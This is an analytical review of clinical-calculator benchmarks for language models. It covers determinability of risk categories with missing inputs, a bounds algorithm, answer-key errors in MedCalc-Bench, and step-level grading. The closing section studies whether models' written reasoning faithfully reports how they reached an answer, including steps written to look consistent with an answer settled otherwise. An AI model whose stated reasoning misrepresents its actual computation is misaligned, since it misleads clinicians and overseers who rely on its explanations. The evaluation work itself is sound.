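A category is determinable if it is the same whatever the values of the missing inputs. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) expresses this for a score with one threshold T. If S_min and S_max are the lowest and highest totals still possible, the category is determinable when S_min ≥ T or S_max < T, and undeterminable otherwise. With several thresholds, as in HEART, the range from S_min to S_max must not cross any of them.

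A doctor may still need the troponin result to diagnose a heart attack, even if it can't change the HEART category.

The definition also counts every possibility, however unlikely. Suppose nobody measured the 75-year-old man's bilirubin on either day. His fall in urine output adds 4 points, and his liver subscore could have changed by anything from −4 to +4, so his SOFA total rose by between 0 and 8 points. The sepsis threshold is a rise of 2, so the label is strictly undeterminable, even though his liver subscore would have had to fall by at least 3 points in a day to keep him below the threshold. If the baseline is zero instead of the previous day's total, the label is determinable, because his first-day total would be between 5 and 9.

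### The bounds algorithm

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Unknown is not normal*, describes a method that leaves this check to ordinary code:

1. A language model reads the note and marks each input as present, absent or unknown. For anything it marks as present or absent, it must copy the supporting words. If those words don't occur exactly in the note, the code changes the input to unknown.
2. The code splits each unknown number at the rule's cut-points. A respiratory rate with a single cut-point at 30 has only two ranges to consider.
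3. It combines these ranges in every possible way and calculates the total for each combination.
4. If all the totals fall in one category, it returns that category.
5. Otherwise, it picks out the unknown inputs that could still change the category for at least one combination of the others. It asks the clinician about one of them and returns to step 3 with the answer.
6. If no question can settle the category, it abstains.

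The pneumonia score CURB-65, for example, gives one point each for confusion, urea above 7 mmol/l, a respiratory rate of 30 or more, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Its categories are 0–1, 2, and 3 or more. *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a note about a 70-year-old man with a blood pressure of 87/55, a respiratory rate of 18 and high urea. The note doesn't mention confusion. He already has 3 points, and confusion could only raise his score to 4, which is in the same category, so the algorithm doesn't prompt for the missing finding.

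If the laboratory hadn't measured his urea, he would have 2 documented points and a possible total of 2 to 4. The algorithm might check for confusion first. If he is confused, he has at least 3 points and the urea no longer matters. If he isn't, the total is 2 or 3 and the algorithm requests the urea. It would never need his diastolic pressure, because a systolic pressure of 87 already earns the blood pressure point.

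An input can also seem unknown because a model overlooked it. When GPT-3.5 checked this note for the benchmark, it listed urea, respiratory rate and age as missing, though the note includes all three. With the bounds method, an oversight like this leads at most to an unnecessary question. Marking an unmentioned finding as absent does more harm, because the code then treats the finding as known.

Some calculators use a formula instead of points. Cockcroft–Gault estimates kidney function for a man as (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), and its categories change at 30 and 60. Increasing any one input either always raises the result or always lowers it, so the code only needs to check the ends of the range. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 who weighs between 70 and 85 kg, the result is between 56 and 67. That range includes 60, so the code requests his exact weight.

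### Do models recognise when a category is determinable?

Watanabe and colleagues tested this with 16 scores and two tasks. In the explanation task, a model described a score's components and points, and a physician checked the answer. On average, the models got 88% right. In the decision task, a model read a short case and chose "met", "not met" or "unable to determine" for a criterion such as severe pancreatitis. Each model did this task only for scores it had explained correctly, so ignorance of the rule can't account for its mistakes.

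Of the 94 cases, 32 had complete information, 30 had gaps that didn't affect the category and 32 had gaps that did. Each model answered under three prompts. The first was a plain request for a judgment, the second included an instruction to think step by step, and the third added a long warning to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

| | Answered too early, plain prompt | Answered too early, with warning | Wrong on determinable cases, plain prompt | Wrong on determinable cases, with warning |
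|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89% | 43% | 15% | 15% |
| o3-pro | 66% | 53% | 3% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 43% | 30% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 23% | 7% | 7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 14% | 19% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57% | 11% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38% | 31% | 20% | 28% |
| All models | 56% | 36% | 11% | 14% |

The first two columns show how often a model gave a definite answer to an undeterminable case. Most of the errors in the last two columns were needless abstentions. Step-by-step prompting gave 45% and 10% overall. With complete information, every model was right at least 93% of the time, so the missing inputs caused the errors. Each figure for a single model comes from only 21 to 32 cases and has a sampling error of up to about 10 points.

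In the step-by-step answers, 102 of the 125 errors came from filling in a plausible value for something the case didn't mention. One case was a 46-year-old man with pancreatitis whose calcium, urea, albumin and LDH (an enzyme) were missing. He had no points so far, and 3 points would have classified the illness as severe. Gemini 3 Pro did the arithmetic of the bounds method correctly, working out that at least three of the four missing results would have to be abnormal for him to reach 3. But it replaced the method's last step with a guess, answering "not met" because the other results looked reassuring.

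Another 18 errors came from treating any missing finding as if it could change the answer. GPT-5.2 gave a newborn 7 points on the Apgar score, where 7 or more is normal. The missing item, muscle tone, could only add points, but the model still chose "unable to determine".

The counts for each model add up to 666 responses, so the 125 errors are a rate of 19%. Watanabe and colleagues give the total as 333 responses, which would make the rate 38%. The warning cut GPT-5.2's early answers by half and Gemini 3 Pro's by more than a third, and neither model did worse on determinable cases. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reducing early answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Across all eight models, the warning prevented 44 early answers and added 5 errors on determinable cases.

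### Newer models and real hospital records

These models date from 2025 or earlier. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 750 cases from MIMIC-IV. Each system searched a patient's record with tools, then answered yes or no, or deferred by answering "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". When deferring was correct, the systems still answered yes or no in 21% to 55% of cases (32% for Opus 5 and 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol). When the record settled the question, they deferred in 7% to 17% of cases. Of the 25 scenarios, the one based on CURB-65 had the lowest average accuracy, at 37%.

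One patient had liver disease, confusion and fluid in the abdomen. A dangerous infection of that fluid could have caused the confusion, but nobody had taken a sample to test. Seven of the sixteen systems still treated the infection as ruled out. In all, thirteen gave a firm answer about the cause, some with a stated confidence of 95% or more.

The reference answers here come from a vote among three language models, so they are less certain than those in ClinDet-Bench, which follow from arithmetic. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with 64 of 70 answers after reading the models' reports. Errors of this size in the reference could shift the rates, but hardly enough to explain why all 16 systems answered too early more often than they deferred needlessly. *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty* (2026) found the same tendency on medical multiple-choice questions, where models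 rarely chose "I abstain" when it replaced the correct option.

### Asking a clinician

Vera Zúñiga tested the bounds method on 1,200 synthetic emergency patients, 200 for each of six calculators: HEART, CURB-65, Cockcroft–Gault, qSOFA for suspected sepsis, and PERC and Wells for a blood clot in the lungs. A program generated the patients and gave each input a 30% chance of being left out of the note. In half of the final cases, the documented facts didn't determine the category. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the notes, which included traps such as results from an earlier visit. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, read the notes, and a simulated clinician used the hidden true values to answer questions.

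The comparison included a policy that asked about every unknown input, one that treated missing inputs as normal, and an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5. The agent read the note itself and decided when to ask a question, run the calculator or answer.

| | Ask about everything | Opus 5.5 agent | Bounds | Missing = normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ideal clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 99.4% | 99.6% | 99.4% | 91.2% |
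| Questions per case | 1.78 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| Answered too early | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.0% |
| Under-triage | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| **Unreliable clinician** | | | | |
| Correct category | 87.0% | 83.5% | 87.0% | 88.0% |
| Answered too early | 0.0% | 2.7% | 0.0% | 38.7% |
| Under-triage | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 8.4% |

Treating missing inputs as normal under-triaged about one patient in twelve, meaning it placed them in a lower risk category than the true one. The bounds method avoided under-triage with half as many questions as asking about everything. But this advantage depends on having someone to ask. On an old record with nobody to consult, the method could only abstain in the cases that couldn't be determined.

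The unreliable clinician couldn't answer 10% of the questions, answered 5% wrongly and gave some numbers only as a range. Treating missing inputs as normal then had the highest accuracy, 88.0%, because the study counts an abstention as an error and a policy that rarely asks questions rarely has to abstain. A hospital that compared accuracy alone would choose this policy, even though it under-triages 8.4% of patients. When the bounds method did answer, it was right about 97% of the time, compared with 89–91% for treating missing inputs as normal.

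If the bounds method assigns the highest category still possible instead of abstaining, it puts roughly 10–13% of patients in too high a category when the clinician is unreliable. Vera Zúñiga calls this the safe direction for errors, but it can lead to unnecessary tests and hospital stays.

The agent did almost as well as the bounds method, and slightly better on deliberately messy notes (99.8% against 98.6%). About one in ten of its questions could not have changed the category. Its rate of early answers, 0.2%, was far below the rates in the other two benchmarks. A better model may be part of the reason, but the task was also easier because the agent had a list of the inputs, a calculator and someone to ask, whereas the systems in CliniCARE-Bench had to notice for themselves that something was missing from a large record.

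Vera Zúñiga warns that the absolute accuracies are optimistic. The notes are synthetic and cleaner than real ones. They also come from the same family of models as the main reader, which may have raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The simulated clinician's mistakes follow a simple pattern. One physician, the author, reviewed how the study interpreted the six rules and which patient characteristics it assumed.

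### The case for reading silence as normal

There is a reasonable argument for treating an unmentioned finding as normal. Doctors don't have time to write down every normal finding, so they focus on what is abnormal or relevant. They are also less likely to order a bilirubin test if they see no sign of liver trouble. A finding's absence from the record is therefore some evidence that it is normal. The convention also gives every patient a score. If about 70% of the records in the sepsis study lack a bilirubin result, as the models' answers suggest, excluding incomplete records would discard most of the data.

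Counting unmentioned findings as absent also gives each benchmark question a single correct answer. MedCalc-Bench (Khandekar et al.) follows this convention, mostly for yes-or-no findings such as a past stroke, because every numerical input had to be in the note.

Benchmarks disagree about how to treat findings that the record doesn't mention. One ClinDet-Bench case is a 65-year-old man with an irregular heartbeat, and the text doesn't mention whether he has had a stroke, diabetes or heart failure. ClinDet-Bench's correct answer about his stroke risk is "unable to determine". MedCalc-Bench counts unmentioned findings as absent, which would give him 0 points and low risk. Some of the premature answers in ClinDet-Bench may therefore come from models following this convention, which the prompt didn't rule out. The convention doesn't explain such answers in the pancreatitis case, where the missing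 inputs were laboratory values.

How good the convention is depends on what doctors leave out. Let p be the share of patients who have a finding, a the probability that a doctor records it when it is present, and b the probability that a doctor records its absence. The probability that a patient has an unmentioned finding is

p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)].

Suppose 40% of patients have high blood pressure. If doctors record its presence 95% of the time and its absence 50% of the time, only about 6% of patients whose notes don't mention it have it. If doctors record presence and absence each 70% of the time, the figure is 40%, the same as for all patients, so a missing mention isn't evidence either way.

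The program left out inputs at random, so the synthetic patients match the second case. This is a harsh test of the convention, so the 8.5% under-triage rate probably overstates the harm in notes where doctors reliably record abnormal findings. Even so, the convention was wrong in only about a fifth of the cases where it answered too early.

Its accuracy also depends on how much is missing. With perfect reading of the notes and a natural mix of cases, it gave the right category for 96% of patients when 10% of inputs were missing, 90% when 30% were missing, and 82% when half were missing. For scores that only add points, its mistakes are all underestimates, because counting an unknown finding as absent can never make the total too high.

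Vera Zúñiga also used 584 real case reports from MedCalc-Bench. Haiku found enough information to determine the category in 52% of them. The share was 90% for PERC, 88% for Cockcroft–Gault, 49% for CURB-65, 19% for Wells and 13% for HEART. PERC's share is high because a single positive finding settles the category. HEART needs several inputs, including an ECG, a troponin result and a judgment about the patient's history. The HEART figure is unstable, however. It was 60% in a separate set of 20 notes, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

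Treating missing inputs as normal gave the benchmark's "correct" category for 69% of the 584 reports and only 22% of the HEART reports. Vera Zúñiga counts this as evidence against the convention, but the benchmark's answers already follow it. For HEART, the study's code reproduced all the benchmark's answers from the benchmark's own list of inputs, so the disagreements must come from which inputs Haiku found in the notes. For example, if the benchmark's annotators judged a patient's history suspicious and Haiku marked it as unknown, the convention would give it 0 points.

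A cleaner test would compare scores based on a note alone with scores based on everything the hospital measured. MIMIC-IV contains both notes and measurements for many patients, so researchers could already make this comparison for laboratory values and vital signs.

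## How tests grade an answer, and whether their answer keys are right

A model's reported accuracy is the share of its answers that match the test's answer key, so it depends on how close a match has to be and on whether the key is right. In February 2026, researchers graded the same answers from four frontier models against two different answer keys for MedCalc-Bench. All four models scored 16 to 23 percentage points higher on one key than on the other.

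### How MedCalc-Bench got its answer key

Khandekar and colleagues took the benchmark's 55 calculators from the "popular" list on MDCalc. Of these, 36 are equations, such as Cockcroft–Gault, and 19 are point scores, such as HEART. The team gathered more than 180,000 public patient notes, including published case reports and exam questions. GPT-3.5 picked out notes that suited each calculator, and GPT-4 extracted the inputs. Medical professionals then checked and corrected these inputs, and a script for each calculator computed the answer from them.

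Only 34 calculators had a suitable note after this check. The team generated notes from templates for ten others, all of them equations. Clinicians wrote 20 notes for each of the remaining 11, all of them point scores, so more than half of the point scores rely on notes written for the test. The finished test had 1,047 cases, which had about five inputs on average and at most 31.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

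GPT-4, the best model in the 2024 study, got 21% of cases right when it gave only an answer, 38% when it wrote out its steps first, and 51% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. With the example, its accuracy was 78% on physical measurements, 34% on risk scores and 28% on severity scores, the group closest to SOFA.

Some later scores appear in Krohn-Grimberghe's audit of the benchmark. Others come from *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, in which Ye, Tawfik and colleagues recomputed much of the answer key.

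| Model | Help beyond the question | Answer key | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | worked example | original | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | original | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | "Verified" edition | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | long reasoning, Python | probably original | 61.3% |
| Four frontier models, February 2026 | web search, code | original | 62.5–69.4% |
| The same four models, same answers | web search, code | recomputed | about 79–92% |

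The last range is approximate. It adds the reported gain of 16 to 23 points to the lowest and highest scores in the row above. Frontier models released since February may do better.

DeepSeek-R1 appears twice, with scores 13 points apart. Different answer keys may explain part of the gap, and different prompts or grading software may explain the rest. Khandekar's team began releasing corrected editions in November 2025. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, describes a version with 1,100 questions, 20 for each calculator. Ye and colleagues note that the release notes for the new editions are brief and that many researchers still use the original. A score is therefore hard to compare with others if its edition isn't named.

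### Grading the steps as well as the answer

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Steps*, argue that checking only the final answer hides many mistakes. They removed 108 faulty cases from MedCalc-Bench and had a language model from DeepSeek grade each remaining answer in four steps:

- **Formula:** does the formula or scoring rule match the reference for that calculator?
- **Extraction:** did the model find every input and copy its value correctly?
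- **Calculation:** is the arithmetic right for the formula and values the model wrote?
- **Final answer:** does the result match the key?

An answer counts as correct only if it passes all four checks. Under this rule, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 62.7% to 43.6%, so about three in ten of the answers that ordinary grading accepted failed at least one check.

The usual 5% tolerance can be wide enough to accept an answer from the wrong formula. In one case, the correct answer was a corrected sodium of 137.2 mmol/l, and a model that used the wrong formula got 135.4. The benchmark accepts anything from 130.4 to 144.1, a wider span than the normal range of about 135 to 145. Wang and colleagues describe a tighter rule, under which an answer with two decimal places must be within 0.005 of the correct one. Under their printed instructions, though, the grader must accept answers rounded to the nearest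 whole number, so the tolerance it applied in practice may have been looser. GPT-4o's 19-point fall combines the effects of the extra checks and the tighter tolerance.

Wang and colleagues also define two measures that show where answers fail. The conditional correctness of a step is the probability that it is right, given that all the earlier steps were right. Its first-error attribution rate is the share of wrong answers in which this step was the first to fail. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, with these results:

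| Step | Right so far | Conditional correctness | First-error attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 80 of 100 | 80% | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| Extraction | 60 of 80 | 75% | 20 of 46 (43%) |
| Calculation | 54 of 60 | 90% | 6 of 46 (13%) |
| Final answer | 54 of 54 | 100% | 0 of 46 (0%) |

The conditional figures multiply to the overall accuracy: 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.54. The model is worse at extraction than at the formula step, but each is the first error in 20 answers because fewer answers reach extraction without an error.

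Conditional correctness resembles the forced derivation correctness in the sepsis study, but the two can give different results because Staniek and colleagues supplied correct earlier steps for every record, while Wang and colleagues count only the cases in which the model got the earlier steps right by itself. Those cases are probably easier than average, so a conditional correctness of 90% for calculation may overestimate how accurately the model would calculate on the rest.

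In one experiment by the MedRaC team, the first error was in the formula in 72% of wrong answers when the model had to recall the formula from memory. That fell to 21% when software looked up the formula, as it does in the MedRaC system. There were also far fewer wrong answers, so the share of all answers whose first error was in the formula fell from 54% to 7%.

### Eight kinds of error

Wang and colleagues also sorted the errors into eight categories. The counts below are for Llama 3.1 8B on the 940 remaining cases, first with written steps alone and then with a worked example added. One answer can contain several kinds of error.

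| Kind of error | Example | Written steps | With worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | using Cockcroft–Gault where CKD-EPI is needed | 757 | 295 |
| Arithmetic | adding 1 + 2 + 1 and getting 5 | 426 | 455 |
| Missing input | calculating without the patient's weight | 308 | 152 |
| Clinical misinterpretation | treating a trace of fluid in the abdomen as none | 305 | 241 |
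| Wrong value extracted | using yesterday's creatinine | 301 | 194 |
| Unit conversion | treating 134 µmol/l of creatinine as 134 mg/dl | 204 | 82 |
| Demographic adjustment | leaving out the factor of 0.85 for women | 148 | 44 |
| Rounding | rounding so much that the answer falls outside the tolerance | 11 | 5 |

The worked example cut formula errors by 61%, which makes sense because it shows how to apply the calculator. It cut clinical misinterpretations by only 21%, because it doesn't help much with judging whether a new patient meets a criterion. Arithmetic errors rose slightly. These proportions are for a small 2024 model, and a frontier model that can run code would probably make far fewer arithmetic errors.

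### How good is the grader?

Wang and colleagues compared their automatic grader with two medical experts and two students from related fields, using 46 answers. The table shows how often each pair agreed on whether a step was right.

| Step | Two experts | Grader and experts | Experts and students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 84.8% | 90.2% | 72.3% |
| Extraction | 84.8% | 78.3% | 78.1% |
| Calculation | 89.1% | 88.1% | 66.6% |
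| Final answer | 95.7% | 97.8% | 91.3% |

The grader agreed with the experts about as often as the experts agreed with each other, except perhaps on extraction. With 46 answers, differences of a few points could easily be chance. The experts disagreed with each other on about one formula in seven, so people don't always agree on what counts as a correct step.

Grading errors matter more when an answer must pass four checks. If a grader wrongly rejected 5% of correct steps, with each error independent of the others, a fully correct answer would pass all four checks only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The agreement figures do not separate wrongly rejected steps from wrongly accepted ones, so GPT-4o's true accuracy under the four-step rule could be somewhat higher than 43.6%.

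The error categories are less certain than the pass marks. Across the six categories compared, the grader agreed with the experts 73% to 90% of the time, and the students agreed with the experts more often in every category. Llama's error counts therefore give only a rough ranking. The fall in formula errors from 757 to 295 is too large to dismiss, but the differences between missing inputs (308), misinterpretations (305) and wrong values (301) are too small to be meaningful.

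### A Chinese test with four stages

*CMedCalc-Bench* (Zhang, Zhu and Wu, 2025) uses a similar approach for 1,143 cases in Chinese, with four stages: knowing the formula, extracting the inputs, converting units and calculating. Twelve of its 69 calculators have no equivalent in MedCalc-Bench. They require the model to assign a grade from a description, such as the New York Heart Association's class of heart failure, which depends on how much activity brings on symptoms.

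People did more of the work on this answer key. Two annotators independently labelled all the cases and disagreed on 186 (16%). A senior annotator settled the disagreements and reviewed the rest. The models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, reached at best 67% accuracy on equations, 73% on descriptive grades and 46% on point scores, which were again the hardest group.

DeepSeek-V3's percentages on the equations fall from stage to stage, and the last one equals its overall accuracy, so each percentage appears to be the share of answers with no error up to that stage.

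| Right up to this stage | Written steps | With worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | 61.4% | 71.8% |
| Extraction | 59.5% | 71.1% |
| Unit conversion | 59.3% | 71.1% |
| Calculation | 52.7% | 66.5% |

If so, the first error was in the formula in more than 80% of the wrong answers under both prompts. Once DeepSeek-V3 had the right formula, it extracted the inputs correctly at least 97% of the time. But Zhang and colleagues found many of their notes by searching for the names of the required inputs, which favours notes that state them plainly. In the sepsis study, by contrast, one of the main difficulties was finding and combining the inputs, which tests built on short notes barely measure.

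### How many of the reference answers are wrong?

Ye and colleagues audited the original MedCalc-Bench answer key in two rounds, using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. In the first round, the model reviewed each reference answer, along with the inputs and rules behind it, five times. It flagged 279 of the 1,047 answers (26.6%), across 40 of the 55 calculators, in at least four of the five runs.

In the second round, the model received only the note and the question and calculated the answer from scratch, again five times. The runs agreed closely enough to give a new result for 887 cases. In 220 of these, the new answer differed from the old one by more than 5%, and in 66 the runs agreed that the question couldn't be answered from the note. Together, these are 286 of 1,047 cases, or 27.3%.

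Ye and colleagues call this a minimum because it counts none of the 160 cases without a new result as wrong. But the same language model did both rounds, so the similar totals could partly reflect mistakes it made twice. Some of the 286 disagreements also come from different conventions. MedCalc-Bench treats unmentioned findings as absent, while the auditing model was instructed to answer "unknown" when a required input was clearly missing.

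Three physicians then recalculated 50 of the 286 disputed cases, with one physician per case. Their answers agreed with the recomputed key in 37 cases (74%) and with the original in 10 (20%). For point scores below 20, a difference of one point counted as agreement, which is looser than MedCalc-Bench's exact-match rule.

The 20% comes from 50 cases that Ye and colleagues drew from a ranking of how far the two keys differed, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole original key. The 601 cases on which the keys agreed could not be selected. If the physicians rejected 80% of the original answers across all 286 disputed cases, about 229 answers would be wrong, or 22% of the test. The true share could be lower, because the physicians reviewed the larger disagreements, or higher, because some of the other 761 answers may also be wrong.

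Ye and colleagues describe several causes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have used a haemoglobin value as the albumin value. The script for the Glasgow Coma Scale counted one value twice. Another question required a sodium correction meant for high blood sugar, though the patient's blood sugar was low.

Other questions have more than one defensible answer. Some notes cover weeks of illness, and the question doesn't specify which day to score. Guidelines also change. To convert the painkiller methadone to an equivalent dose of morphine, an older American rule multiplies doses above 60 mg a day by 12, while the current one multiplies them by 4.7. A daily dose of 80 mg is therefore equivalent to 960 mg of morphine under the old rule and 376 mg under the new one.

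Wang and colleagues removed only 10% of the cases, partly because they looked for clear faults and treated the rest of the key as valid. One such fault was that the benchmark's upper and lower limits were swapped when the correct answer was below zero, so no response could pass. Their cleaning probably missed some errors. When they chose 50 answers for the human graders, apparently from the cleaned set, they replaced two and dropped four more because of problems with the reference answers.

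This many errors in the answer key limit how well the test can distinguish between strong models. The original and recomputed answers conflict in 286 of the 887 cases that have both. A model that matched every recomputed answer would therefore score only about 68% (601 of 887) on the original key. Two of the four frontier models had already reached about that level, scoring 67.8% and 69.4%.

The recomputed key may overstate these models' accuracy. It leaves out the 160 cases on which Gemini's runs didn't produce a consistent answer, which are probably harder than average. The four models also had the same kinds of tools as Gemini (web search and code), so they may have found the same sources or made the same mistakes. But the physicians preferred the recomputed answers by a wide margin, so the original key seems to have understated the models' accuracy considerably.

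### Errors in the calculator code

Before giving models each calculator's rule in an open-book experiment, Krohn-Grimberghe compared the benchmark's 55 scripts with published sources. The review relied partly on language models and found at least 20 errors.

One error was a typo in the script for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds points for long-term illnesses. The script looked for an entry called "liver_diease" instead of "liver_disease", so it gave 0 points for liver disease to every patient who had it. It still returned a plausible total instead of stopping with an error message, which would have revealed the mistake at once.

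The script for APACHE II, a severity score for intensive care, had a similar fault. Two parts of the code used different names for severe organ failure or a weakened immune system, so the script never added the points for chronic illness. When GPT-5.2-Thinking tried the cases that a weaker model had failed, it was marked wrong on 58, and this fault accounted for 10 of them. Those cases came from the "Verified" edition, so some errors remained after the corrections.

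The SOFA script also had errors in how it handled the oxygen fraction and in the dose ranges for drugs that support circulation. These errors affect the respiratory and cardiovascular subscores. Krohn-Grimberghe does not count how many reference answers they changed. A script error affects only patients whose values reach the faulty line, but it affects all of them in the same way. Checking each extracted value by hand, as Khandekar and colleagues did, would not reveal such an error.

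### A placeholder worth six points

The answer key in the sepsis study is calculated by code entirely from measurements, so it has no errors from misread notes, but it still depends on choices about missing data. For SAPS II, Claude wrote the code that spells out each reference calculation, using the published definitions and the sepsis code that Staniek and colleagues had written by hand.

The woman in the SAPS II example gets 6 points for an oxygen ratio of 770, though only patients on a ventilator should get points for this ratio. No patient could reach 770 at normal air pressure, so the number is very probably a placeholder for a missing measurement. Checking the study's public code could settle this.

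A high placeholder for a missing oxygen ratio makes sense in SOFA, where any ratio of 400 or more scores 0. The study's rule of using 0 for missing data presumably also means 0 points, not a measured value of 0, because a platelet count of 0 would score 4. In SAPS II, however, the placeholder of 770 scores 0 only if the program also checks that the patient isn't on a ventilator. Without that check, it adds 6 points to the patient's total even though the ratio wasn't measured.

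If the woman was breathing unaided, her total should be 31 instead of 37, and her predicted risk of death 12% instead of 20%.

The models' results fit this explanation. Oxygen points from Me-LLaMA, one of the weaker models, matched the key's rule in 62% of records, compared with 29% for both Qwen and Llama 70B. Me-LLaMA might have copied the 6 points from the example while the stronger models applied the table, though there may be other reasons.

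### Reading an accuracy figure

Let a be the share of cases a model truly gets right, w the share of reference answers that are wrong, and c the probability that the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. If wrong reference answers are equally common in easy and hard cases, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − w) + cw.

Suppose a quarter of the answers in the key are wrong, and models give the same wrong answer as the key on 5% of those questions. A model that is right in 90% of cases then scores 69%, and one that is right in 80% scores 61%. The better model still ranks higher, but both scores are far too low and the gap between them is smaller than it should be.

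Training can raise c, because a model trained on a faulty key also learns the key's errors. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, rewarding one for matching the original key and the other for matching recomputed answers. On the 50 cases that the physicians had worked out, both copies scored 28% before training. Afterward, the copy trained on the original key scored 38% and the other scored 52%. These cases exaggerate the difference because the two keys disagree on all of them. On two later editions of MedCalc-Bench and a medical exam, the copy trained on recomputed answers was ahead by only about 1 point. Even so, a high score from a model trained on the benchmark's own examples may partly reflect errors learned from the key.

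A fixed, corrected edition makes comparisons fairer, which is why Zhong and colleagues chose one, but it doesn't make the test more like hospital work. The questions in MedCalc-Bench name the calculator, while a doctor may ask only how serious a patient's condition is. *MedCalc-Pro* (2026) adds questions that don't name a calculator, and others in which one calculator uses the result of another.

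A model's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to its accuracy on any single score. SOFA is one of 55 calculators, and most of the others are equations. In an edition with 20 questions per calculator, a model that gets 16 SOFA questions right has a measured accuracy of 80%, but its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Measuring an accuracy near 90% to within 3 percentage points would take about 400 SOFA cases and an answer key that specifies the version of the table, the time window and how to treat missing values.

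## Whether the written steps report the computation

Comparing written steps with an answer key shows whether the steps are right, but not whether the model used them to reach its answer. Suppose a model lists six correct subscores for the 75-year-old man's second day and then reports a total of 9. It may have added the subscores, but if a nurse had already typed "SOFA 9" into the record, it could have written the same response by copying that number.

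A model's written steps can have four properties that are easy to confuse. They are plausible if a knowledgeable reader finds them convincing, and correct if each step matches the record and the published rule. They are consistent with the answer if the answer follows from them under that rule. They are faithful if they report the computation that produced the answer.

Written steps can have any one of these four properties without the other three. The invented examples below all concern the man's second day, when his true total is 9.

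| The only property | Steps and answer | Where the number came from |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | "His blood pressure has improved and his kidneys are working well, so his total has fallen to 3." | a typical total for such patients |
| Correct | "Nervous system 2, cardiovascular 1, respiration 2, coagulation 0, liver 0. Creatinine is 0.4 and the renal subscore is 4. The total is 5." | the previous day's total |
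| Consistent | "The coma scale is 2, which scores 4 points, and everything else scores 0. The total is 4." | a worked example in the prompt |
| Faithful | "Many patients score about 6, so the total is 6." | what the steps describe |

The correct steps look wrong because they list 4 renal points next to a normal creatinine without mentioning the urine output. The internally consistent steps start from a coma scale score below 3, which is impossible.

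A reader with the record and the rule table can judge whether the written steps are plausible, correct and consistent. The reader can't tell from the text alone whether the steps are faithful, because that depends on what happened inside the network. Some studies use "faithful" differently. *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it is true to the input text, which is closer to what this section calls correct. By that definition, 91% to 96% of ChatGPT's explanations were faithful.

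### What derivation correctness measures

Derivation correctness measures whether each written step follows from the ones before it. Staniek and colleagues say that it doesn't prove the steps reflect the computation behind the prediction.

A program that wrote the same SOFA total for both days and "no sepsis" for every patient would have 100% derivation correctness for the label. The label would always follow from the totals, even though the program never used them to choose it.

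Easy arithmetic can inflate the figures for real models too, as it did for Llama 70B's change in SOFA. Qwen3.6-27B's sepsis label follows from its own written steps in 97% of records, but it follows from correct steps in only 68%.

### Two cases of faulty steps

The medical model HuatuoGPT-o1-8B called a rise from 4 to 6 a one-point increase, then used the suspected infection to override the two-point requirement it had just stated. It got the 6 by assuming the worst, without forecasting any measurements. Staniek and colleagues call this "fluent but unfaithful reasoning".

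The transcript shows that the steps are incorrect and contradict each other, but not whether they are unfaithful. The network may have got the subtraction wrong and then been swayed towards sepsis by the mention of an infection, in which case the steps accurately report a bad computation. Or the answer may have been nearly settled before the subtraction, and the statement about overriding the rule only made the text consistent with it.

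To test whether the answer depended on the subtraction, the evaluators could change "one-point" to "two-point" in the text and let the model continue. If it still wrote that the infection overrides the rule, the subtraction probably had little to do with the answer. They could also remove the suspected infection from the question. If the model still predicted sepsis, the infection wasn't the reason either.

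The sodium case from Wang and colleagues, in which the 5% tolerance accepted an answer from the wrong formula, is nearly the reverse. A 57-year-old man has a measured sodium of 127 and a glucose of 527, and the question asks for his corrected sodium by a formula published in 1999:

- The correct calculation is 127 + 0.024 × (527 − 100) = 137.248.
- The model calculated 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.432.

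The model used the wrong coefficient, which alone would have given 133.8. It also left out the subtraction of 100, which raised the result by 1.6 and partly cancelled the first error.

The steps in this example were probably faithful, although they were wrong. The model's arithmetic is right for its formula, and it is hard to see how it would have arrived at 135.432, to three decimal places, without using that formula. Wang and colleagues present the example as a case of invented steps behind an answer that passes, but it is not evidence of unfaithfulness. The error was easy to find because the steps showed the formula the model had probably used.

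### Changing the steps

A more direct test of faithfulness is to alter the written steps and see whether the answer changes. If it does, the altered text had some influence. If it doesn't, the answer may not have depended on that text, or the model may have recalculated the answer from the question.

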